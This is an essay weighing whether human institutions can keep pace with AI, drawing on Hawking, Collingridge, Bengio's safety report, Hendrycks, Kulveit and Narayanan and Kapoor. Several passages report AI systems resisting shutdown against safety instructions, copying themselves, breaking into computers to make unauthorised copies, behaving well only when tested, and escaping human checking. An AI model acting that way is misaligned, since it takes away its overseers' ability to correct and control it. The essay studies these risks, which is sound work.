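# Can human institutions adapt as fast as AI capabilities grow?

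## The claim and how to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since the early 2010s, and people disagree about whether human societies can adjust as quickly. Most of the adjusting falls to institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and roles by which people act together, such as parliaments, courts, regulators, companies and markets. Scholars of law and technology have studied the gap between inventions and the rules that govern them since the 1970s. Some more pessimistic thinkers argue from biology that humans change too slowly to compete with machines that can improve themselves. The physicist Stephen Hawking made a well-known version of this argument in December 2014.

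Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", would be unable to compete and would be replaced. Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer system that used a basic form of AI, and the interviewer had asked about an upgrade to it. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Carpenter thought full AI would arrive within a few decades, but conceded that nobody could know what would happen once a machine exceeded human intelligence.

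### Hawking's numbers

The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* gave a fuller version. Hawking told the newspaper that genetic engineering would let people "improve the human race", but that the benefits would take about 18 years to appear. Computers, he said, doubled their speed and memory capacity every 18 months, a figure he took from Moore's law, the chip industry's rule of thumb about its rate of progress.

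If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would double 12 times in 18 years and become about four thousand times faster (2¹² = 4,096). The first genetically improved humans, born at the start of that period, would only just be reaching adulthood and showing how much the improvement had helped. The argument does not depend on the exact pace of Moore's law. If computers doubled in speed every two years instead, they would still become 512 times faster over the same period (2⁹ = 512), a far greater improvement than biology could offer.

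The comparison is weaker in what its two figures measure. Speed and memory are not intelligence, since a computer that runs the same program 4,096 times faster gives the same answers sooner. The 18 years is also a delay before a single improvement shows, whereas the 18 months is a rate of compounding growth. Even so, Hawking's 18 years favors biology, because it is the wait for deliberate genetic engineering, and unaided evolution would take far longer.

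The comparison predates 2014. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking*, an article for *The Independent*, reported that Hawking had used the same 18-month doubling in an interview with the German magazine *Focus*. He concluded that people should pursue genetic engineering if they wanted biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones, or that they could wire computers to the human brain so that the machines stayed tools under human control.

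### Three different rates

Hawking's sentence compares human biology with computers but leaves out culture, which is how human societies mostly change. Genes change over many generations, but culture (the skills, technologies, norms and laws that people learn from one another) can change within a lifetime, and institutions are part of culture. AI capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, grows at its own rate. We can therefore infer very little from genetic change about how fast institutions can adapt.

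In the lecture *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) compared how fast useful information accumulates in genes and in writing. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits over the several million years since humans split from the apes, or about one bit a year. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) English-language publishers brought out some 50,000 new books a year, which at two million bits a book is a hundred billion bits. Hawking granted that most of this was garbage, but concluded that useful information still accumulates in writing millions, if not billions, of times faster than in DNA. He argued that people "are more than just our genes" and called the last ten thousand years an "external transmission phase" of evolution.

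Given these figures, the phrase "limited by slow biological evolution" looks mistaken, at least for societies, but the lecture also contains the best defence of it. Hawking pointed out that the brains that process all this information still evolve over hundreds of thousands of years. Someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to get through a national library, so people have to specialise in ever narrower fields, and they do so with the aggressive instincts of their cave-dwelling ancestors. How much this matters for institutions is disputed. Specialisation limits each person, but it also lets a court or a regulator divide among hundreds of people what no single reader could master. Those people still need time to understand one another and agree.

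Printed bits also don't measure how fast institutions adapt, since a library can grow by thousands of books a year while the law stays the same. Institutional adaptation here means a change in rules or practice that lets an institution handle a new condition. It counts as complete when the change takes effect, not when a minister announces it. Some changes are modest, such as rewording laws to cover ships without crews and cars without drivers. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work on the global governance of AI, gives the examples of maritime law, which long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and of traffic laws that make it an offence to leave a car unattended. Other changes, such as building a regulator able to test advanced AI systems, are much larger.

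Hawking thought the time scale of cultural change had shrunk to about 50 years or less. In 50 years, computers would still go through 33 of the doublings he described. So if only speed matters, culture also falls behind computers, though not as far behind as genes do.

### What keeping pace would mean

Raw speed is a poor test, though, because AI capabilities and institutional change have no common unit. A legal system has no equivalent of a doubling in computing power. It is also unclear why a society would need to match a technology's growth to live safely with it. Aviation authorities, for example, need to find out why aircraft crash and get the fault corrected before it kills many more people.

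A more useful meaning of "keeping pace" is correcting harms before they become irreversible. An institution keeps pace if the total time people take to notice a harm, agree on a response and bring it into force is shorter than the time until the harm can no longer be undone. This holds even if the institution's members are far less capable than the machine. *Stephen Hawking on A.I* reproduces a 2015 remark in which Hawking himself came close to this idea, describing the future as a race between the power of technology and "the wisdom with which we use it".

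By this standard, a late rule is not necessarily a failure. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a common pattern in environmental law in which control lags and then catches up. For example, manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up. The article counts this pattern as a success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

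Some AI decisions don't meet that condition from the start. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can still change it or switch it off. Institutions can therefore have much more time to adapt to one system than to another with the same capabilities.

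A serious objection to the corrective standard is that it works only while people can still correct the technology, as they could with cars. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. If an AI system could resist correction effectively, controlling it would come closer to requiring that people match its abilities, and Hawking's version of the contest would return.

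### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Some definitions go further. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up. Calling it an inability presumes that effort and money could not reduce the delay, which is a question that has to be settled with evidence.

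*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) argues that public debate about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies focuses too much on jobs and too little on how slowly public institutions observe, interpret and respond to what the machines do. Liu claims that this delay determines whether anyone catches unemployment, accidents or concentrated power before they become entrenched. Liu does not claim that slow government will always hurt more people than unemployment.

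Even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would need to know what to put in it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 its design was still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with leaded petrol or polluted air. When those problems became obvious decades later, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing many of them too.

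Writers on technology policy constantly cite the dilemma but pay less attention to Collingridge's proposed response, as Genus and Stirling complained in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* after reviewing the literature. Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, in which they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and soon repaired. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and using many small units of production rather than depending on a few large ones. AI has so far developed in nearly the opposite direction, with a few very expensive models underlying products in health care, finance and education.

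Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that the right amount to buy is hardest to judge at the stage when Collingridge wants people to buy it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Developers in a race may also have good reason to accept a less flexible design. Croy rejects the stark choice between ignorance and belated knowledge, because prediction improves by degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. Croy therefore asks only that some of the options under development be easy to correct. This seems right about cost, but part of Collingridge's advice still holds, because even people who can't predict which harm will follow from publishing a model's weights can know that nobody can take them back.

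Past technologies have also been easier to control than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often carries familiar risks. A new engine, for example, still emits gases whose chemistry is well understood. Risk management has worked less well where the causes of harm are new, where the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits the last description closely and probably the other two, so success with familiar risks such as exhaust fumes gives only limited reason to expect success with AI.

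### The evidence dilemma

Governments now use the version of the problem set out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the assessment, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

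This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, which is about technologies becoming entrenched, but Bengio and colleagues worry about rules becoming entrenched too. As an example of how a rule can become outdated, they point to some governments' practice of deciding which AI models need stricter risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when a model is answering, which such a threshold does not capture.

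Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The United Nations panel repeated the warning in July 2026, citing one study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel put more weight on the danger of waiting for evidence, which might arrive too late to use. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio goes further and states that AI capabilities are outpacing governments' ability to adapt. The two bodies are not fully independent, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The contrast between months and years also establishes only that legislation is slower than AI development, not that the harms will become irreversible before legislation takes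 effect or that legislation is the only means of correcting them.

People who accept the mismatch draw different conclusions from it. Hawking argued in 2014 that humans are too slow and that self-improving machines would supersede them. Others hold that institutions can keep pace, because they change through learning and agreement and need only correct the worst harms in time. A third group would slow AI development or make institutions work faster. A fourth approach, which Hawking favoured in 2001, is to enhance people, genetically or by other means, or to connect human brains to machines.

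## The case that humans are too slow to compete

Hawking made his argument in a couple of sentences, so anyone who wants to test it has to fill in some of the steps. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Humans adapt only as fast as their genes change.
2. AI systems improve much faster than genes change, and will eventually redesign themselves.
3. When humans and AI systems compete, the more capable side prevails.
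4. AI systems will therefore supersede humans.

The premise about genes is false as it stands, because people also adapt through culture. But rapid cultural change can be disastrous. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of Nazism, which spread quickly and led millions of Germans to their deaths.

The premise about capability is more plausible. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich describe what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. The comparison leaves out an important difference, since people build AI systems and choose which ones to keep, while gorillas did neither with humans. Hawking also gave no reason why people and AI systems should be rivals, and if they are not, it matters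 less which is more capable.

We can repair the argument by replacing genes with the speed of human thought:

1. Societies adapt to new technology mainly by changing their institutions.
2. An institution can't adapt faster than its members can notice a problem, understand it and agree on a response.
3. People can't do these things much faster than they do now.
4. AI systems have no comparable limit on how fast they improve or act.
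5. If AI keeps improving, it will eventually change the world faster than institutions can respond.

This version of the argument accounts for culture, because culture also depends on people learning and talking to one another. If anything, it overestimates how fast institutions can move. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observes that companies, governments and academic fields tend to move more slowly than the people in them. An employee can stop a shoplifter as quickly as anyone else, but a company usually takes far longer to change its policy on shoplifting.

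### Neurons and transistors

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known comparison between the speeds of brains and computers. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*, he added that nerve signals travel at no more than 100 metres per second, while signals in a computer can travel at the speed of light, about three million times faster.

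The speed of signals also affects how large a mind can be. In a hundredth of a second, a nerve signal travels at most a metre, while light travels 3,000 kilometres. A computer could fill a warehouse and still pass messages from end to end faster than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull.

Some writers have turned these figures into estimates of how fast AI could think. Hendrycks puts the advantage of computer hardware over neurons at between a million and a billion times, and takes the lower figure to be conservative. All else being equal, an AI system would then have the equivalent of 11 days to consider its reply for every second that passed. (A million seconds is about 11.6 days.)

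All else is not equal, because one tick of a processor's clock is too short for a thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes this point about the A100, a chip that many developers have used for AI. Its clock ticks about a billion times a second, but the chip needs about 30 ticks to reach its nearest store of memory and 200 to 350 to reach the next. The article concludes that no useful computation happens in a single tick. The brain also makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once.

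If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get* allows for some of the difference between transistors and neurons by assuming that one neural operation takes a thousand transistor operations to match. A transistor that switches a billion times a second would then do the equivalent of a million neural operations a second, ten thousand times as many as a neuron that fires a hundred times a second. But the figure of a thousand is an assumption, and changing it would change the ratio.

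The comparison does show that physics doesn't limit machines to the speed of the brain. It doesn't show how much faster a machine would solve a real problem, and faster thinking helps only where thinking is the slow part. A drug trial that has to follow patients for a year takes at least a year, however quickly a computer analyses the results. More important for institutions, faster chips don't speed up the people who must read the evidence and agree on a response. One estimate puts the rate of human behaviour at only about 10 bits per second.

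### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse develop the repaired argument in the most detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI contributed as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate. This forecast depends on the trends continuing until AI matches human researchers, and on extra research effort turning into new technology.

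MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first people would land on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, would be over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

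MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and many institutions don't. If everything sped up equally, including human thought and speech, history would take the same course. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a century in which technology advanced at its actual pace but everyone was awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have had to deal with nuclear weapons, computers and genetic engineering in a tenth of the waking time they actually had.

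The missile crisis is an imperfect illustration of this. It lasted 13 days partly because people on both sides needed time to talk, sail ships and wait for replies. Faster research would not by itself have shortened those steps, so a crisis between two human governments might still last about two weeks in an accelerated decade. The danger would be such crises coming ten times as often, perhaps several at once.

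Having to make decisions more often is a different problem from having less time to make each one. A government can handle more decisions by hiring more people and dividing the work among them, but extra staff are little help to a president who has 20 minutes to decide. Asymmetric acceleration clearly implies more decisions, but it implies less time for each only where machines set the pace, as they might in a cyberattack or a financial panic.

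In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill discussed whether a legislature could keep up by sitting around the clock in shifts. He thought this might increase the time politicians spent on the issues, but doubted it would be nearly enough. He put more hope in AI advice, but expected governments, which are responsible for controlling AI, to start using such advice later than private companies because of data privacy concerns and procurement rules.

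### Amdahl's law

AI advice would speed up only part of an institution's work. Computer engineers have a formula for cases like this, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. If a fraction *h* of a job's original time can't be shortened, and the rest becomes *s* times faster, then the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

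However large *s* becomes, the result can never exceed 1/*h*.

Suppose a regulator takes 100 days to approve a product, and that for five of those days officials deliberate in a way that nobody can hurry. If AI makes the other 95 days of work ten times faster, approval takes 14.5 days. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, approval takes just under six days. Even if the work took no time at all, the five days of deliberation would remain, so the whole process can speed up at most 20 times. The limit is much lower where people do more of the work:

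| Share of the original time that nobody can shorten | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The law applies to the time one job takes from start to finish. A regulator with more staff could approve more products at once, even if each took just as long.

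It also matters which steps can't be shortened. As an example of a rigid schedule, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration's meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine, which took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days in advance. The government could shorten the notice period by changing a rule, though the delay also served a purpose by giving outsiders time to prepare. Much of what makes institutions slow is probably procedure like this, not the speed of human thought. That speed limits how fast an institution could ever become, but most institutions are far from the limit.

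Amdahl's law also applies to the technology, which weakens the argument for asymmetric acceleration. If AI designs a thousand new drugs in a week, companies still have to test them on patients and regulators still have to approve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Institutions that fall behind a technology also slow it down, as long as it needs human consent before it can spread.

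This protection lasts only while the human step stays in the process. If people are the slowest part of a company's work, the company can gain a great deal by leaving them out.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies and governments to give AI systems more control. In a scenario he calls speculative, people begin by carefully checking what their AI systems produce. After months or years of finding nothing to correct, they stop checking in order to save money. They then give the systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that agree.

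Hendrycks then applies evolutionary theory to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another. AI systems differ because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different purposes.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and modify existing systems, and reuse their designs and training data.
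- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others. People copy and imitate the AI systems that work best.

These conditions are easy to meet, and even web browsers meet them. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems could also go through generations much faster than people, who take about 20 years to grow up. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

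More controversially, Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He compares an AI agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money for its owner, and other companies will copy it. He doesn't expect AI systems to cooperate with people the way people cooperate with each other, because humans will have little to offer in return once AI systems are far more capable.

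Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in a population. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄.

Here *z* measures how much of the trait each individual has, *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The trait becomes more common if individuals with more of it leave more copies, and rarer if they leave fewer.

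Suppose that half of all AI agents break the law when nobody is watching, and that companies copy those agents 10% more often than the rest. After 50 generations, more than 99% of agents will be lawbreakers. If companies instead copy the lawbreakers 10% less often, less than 1% will be lawbreakers. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict the outcome, which depends on who does the copying and what they want.

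In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich's central argument is that he uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, but draws his conclusion about selfishness from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. Developers do choose which AI systems to build and release, so Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Breeders have made many kinds of dog obedient and gentle by refusing to breed from aggressive animals. Such breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, and it produces roughly the opposite of selfishness.

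Competition has not always made technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and regulators enforce common standards. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 and exposed serious security failures at the airline, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say that nuclear power also became safer as the industry grew.

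They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, since it has many more uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works. They also accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, because an army could breed its systems for aggression, as some people breed dogs for fighting. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", that is, copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

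*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which makes the systems submissive. On this view, we should worry about AI that flatters its users and confirms their unrealistic beliefs, rather than AI that wants to dominate them. This view is too reassuring, because people can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks had already pointed out that developers who reward a system for answers they believe to be true will also reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Dog breeders can usually tell which dogs bite and avoid breeding them, but people would not select against an AI system that misbehaved only when nobody was checking.

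Three researchers warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge", and Boudry published a critical comment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this behaviour, but said the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

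Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want* that breeders chose dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He also argued that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This seems too strong, since companies keep and imitate the models that users like, and users may like a model that misleads them. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves, so the two sides agree on the most important precaution. To enforce the ban, regulators would have to decide when a system counts as able to evolve, and Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that this requires measurable thresholds.

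Selection among AI systems would be most dangerous after people had lost control over which systems spread, but it can't by itself explain how people would lose that control. Commercial pressure to stop checking AI systems is a better explanation, and it doesn't require the systems to evolve selfish traits.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competitive pressure could lead people to lose influence over society even if no AI system rebelled and each one did what its owner asked. In their account, institutions adopt AI readily and then have less and less reason to serve people.

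Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence does more than voting to keep institutions serving people, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

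AI could weaken governments' dependence on their citizens in several ways at once. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would raise most of their money by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them healthy. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Officials might rely on AI to write and interpret laws that had become too complicated for citizens to follow. The nearest existing parallel is a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

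This complicates the idea that an institution keeps pace if it corrects harms before they become irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI administrators could put new regulations into force almost instantly. Such a government would have removed the human step that limits its speed under Amdahl's law, and it might respond to problems faster than any government today. But it would not necessarily respond to the problems that mattered to its citizens, so its speed would be useful to them only if they could still decide what it tried to correct.

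Governments can regulate companies and voters can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between parts of society can also be harmful. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both public policy and public attitudes. Solving a problem in one part of society can also create one in another. If a government supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, its citizens would no longer be poor, but they would depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on them for taxes.

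The best reply is that people can keep political power without being economically useful. Democracies spend heavily on pensions and health care for retirees, partly because retirees vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retirees benefit from living among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that a society with hardly any workers would be different. That answer is reasonable, but it means the outcome depends on politics as well as on who does the work.

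The evidence from rentier states is also inconclusive. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in how a state earns its money. The test is imperfect because Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their labour. But if Norway is a guide, it matters a great deal whether countries secure their citizens' rights before they start to earn their money from AI.

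*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress would continue uninterrupted. This is a serious weakness, because people would probably notice they were losing their jobs while they could still vote, strike and protest, and they might force governments to slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to make such resistance difficult, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They propose that governments track AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, so that people can see how much influence they are losing.

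## The case that institutions can keep pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they reject the assumption that AI will change society about as fast as it improves, which most arguments that humans are too slow rely on. By "normal" they mean that people can control AI as they have controlled other powerful technologies, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

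They reason that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, and that a great deal has to happen between a laboratory building a more capable system and a hospital relying on it. In a presentation of the same name for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Computing power, cost and a shortage of new ideas |
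| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A code editor with built-in AI | Making the product reliable, often through real-world trials |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new skills and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change to suit the technology | Software tailored to each user | Reorganising work, reforming laws and getting many people to agree |

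The argument doesn't require AI research to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected in 2025 that it might, partly because researchers crowd into popular ideas. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still thought the speed of human and organisational change would determine how fast society changed.

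Turning a method into a product can take much longer than inventing it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took over two decades because crashes can hurt people, so the cars couldn't learn from millions of failures as a game-playing program can.

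Institutions also have good reason to hesitate before they use a finished product. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

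Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam power with electricity. Productivity rose only when they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took nearly 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central power station. In a 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that having access to a technology is different from using it well. A company can offer a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still need time to change how they work. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, agrees that people are adopting AI in an ordinary, even boring, way.

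In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes both the slow spread of AI and the proposed speed limits. One reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that a motor could not redesign the factory around itself, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system might do much of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and that improving an AI system's design cannot change a law or settle a dispute between departments. Their answer is stronger for established institutions than for new companies, which can organise themselves around AI from the start.

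### Biology and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the biological side of Hawking's comparison. They think the important question is who has power, the ability to change the world, rather than who is more intelligent. They argue that people get their power from knowledge and tools, including AI, rather than from biology, so we should compare AI with people who use it, not with people working unaided. Narayanan defended this view in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

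Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing pushed people towards the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that they had never meant unaided human brains. They think trained teams with good tools are already nearly as accurate as possible, because the remaining errors are due to chance. A large and lasting AI lead over the best human teams would count against their prediction.

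The comparison is less reassuring if people working with AI stop adding anything to the result. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player working with a computer can hardly do better than accept its moves. If government became more like chess, officials "using AI" might only be approving its decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think few kinds of work are like this, and that people can handle the exceptions by automating only the parts that require speed. In a nuclear reactor, for example, simple automatic controls react faster than any operator could, while people remain in charge of the plant.

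### How a slow institution can control a faster agent

Societies have long used slow institutions to control people and organizations that act faster. Shareholders typically meet once a year, yet they can remove directors who make decisions every day. A parliament can't follow everything a government does, but it can refuse to pass the budget. Courts often rule years after the event, but people obey the law partly because they expect to answer for breaking it.

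This kind of control works under three conditions. The principal must be able to find out what the agent did, the penalty must be large enough to matter, and any harm the agent does in the meantime must be repairable. The first condition failed at Enron, an American energy company whose executives hid its debts from shareholders. The shareholders had the legal power to replace the executives but learned the truth only shortly before the company collapsed in 2001.

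A simple model shows where speed matters. Suppose that an agent gains *g* each time it breaks a rule and does so *r* times a day. Every *T* days the principal carries out a review, which has a probability *p* of exposing the violations and leads to a penalty *F* if it does. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if the expected penalty is larger than everything the agent gained since the last review:

*pF* > *grT*.

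Suppose a company gains $1,000 from each violation and has a 50% chance of getting caught at an annual review. If it breaks the rule once a week, it gains $52,000 a year, and a penalty above $104,000 is enough to deter it. If it uses AI to break the rule a thousand times a day, it gains $365 million a year, and the penalty has to exceed $730 million. But if the regulator uses software to carry out the same review every day, a penalty just above $2 million is enough.

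A slow institution can deter a much faster agent if it sets the rules in advance and has machines check compliance often. However, the number of violations between reviews, *rT*, also determines how much harm the agent does before anyone reacts. Penalties don't undo that harm or prevent accidents.

In some ways AI systems are easier to watch than employees. A company can record every action an AI agent takes, test it on thousands of cases and examine its internal workings. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits before and during use, and monitoring that alerts people when a system behaves unexpectedly. They doubt that a person should approve every action, because the person either approves everything without checking or makes the system too slow to compete. They call it "a mere engineering problem" when a system behaves well only during tests, and say AI can help detect this. That seems overconfident,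 because the United Nations panel warns that we lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems.

Even when people can see a harm, they may be unable to trace its cause. Investigators can usually work out whether the car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators have been slow to act on these feeds, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

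Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so penalties have to fall on the people who build or use it. Penalties can work when a company has a licence to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, with Cruise, a more aggressive one with a poorer safety record. Regulators took away Cruise's licence, and it fell behind Waymo and later shut down. But penalties don't deter an attacker nobody can identify, and a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company whose AI controlled almost every consumer device could do catastrophic damage before it went out of business.

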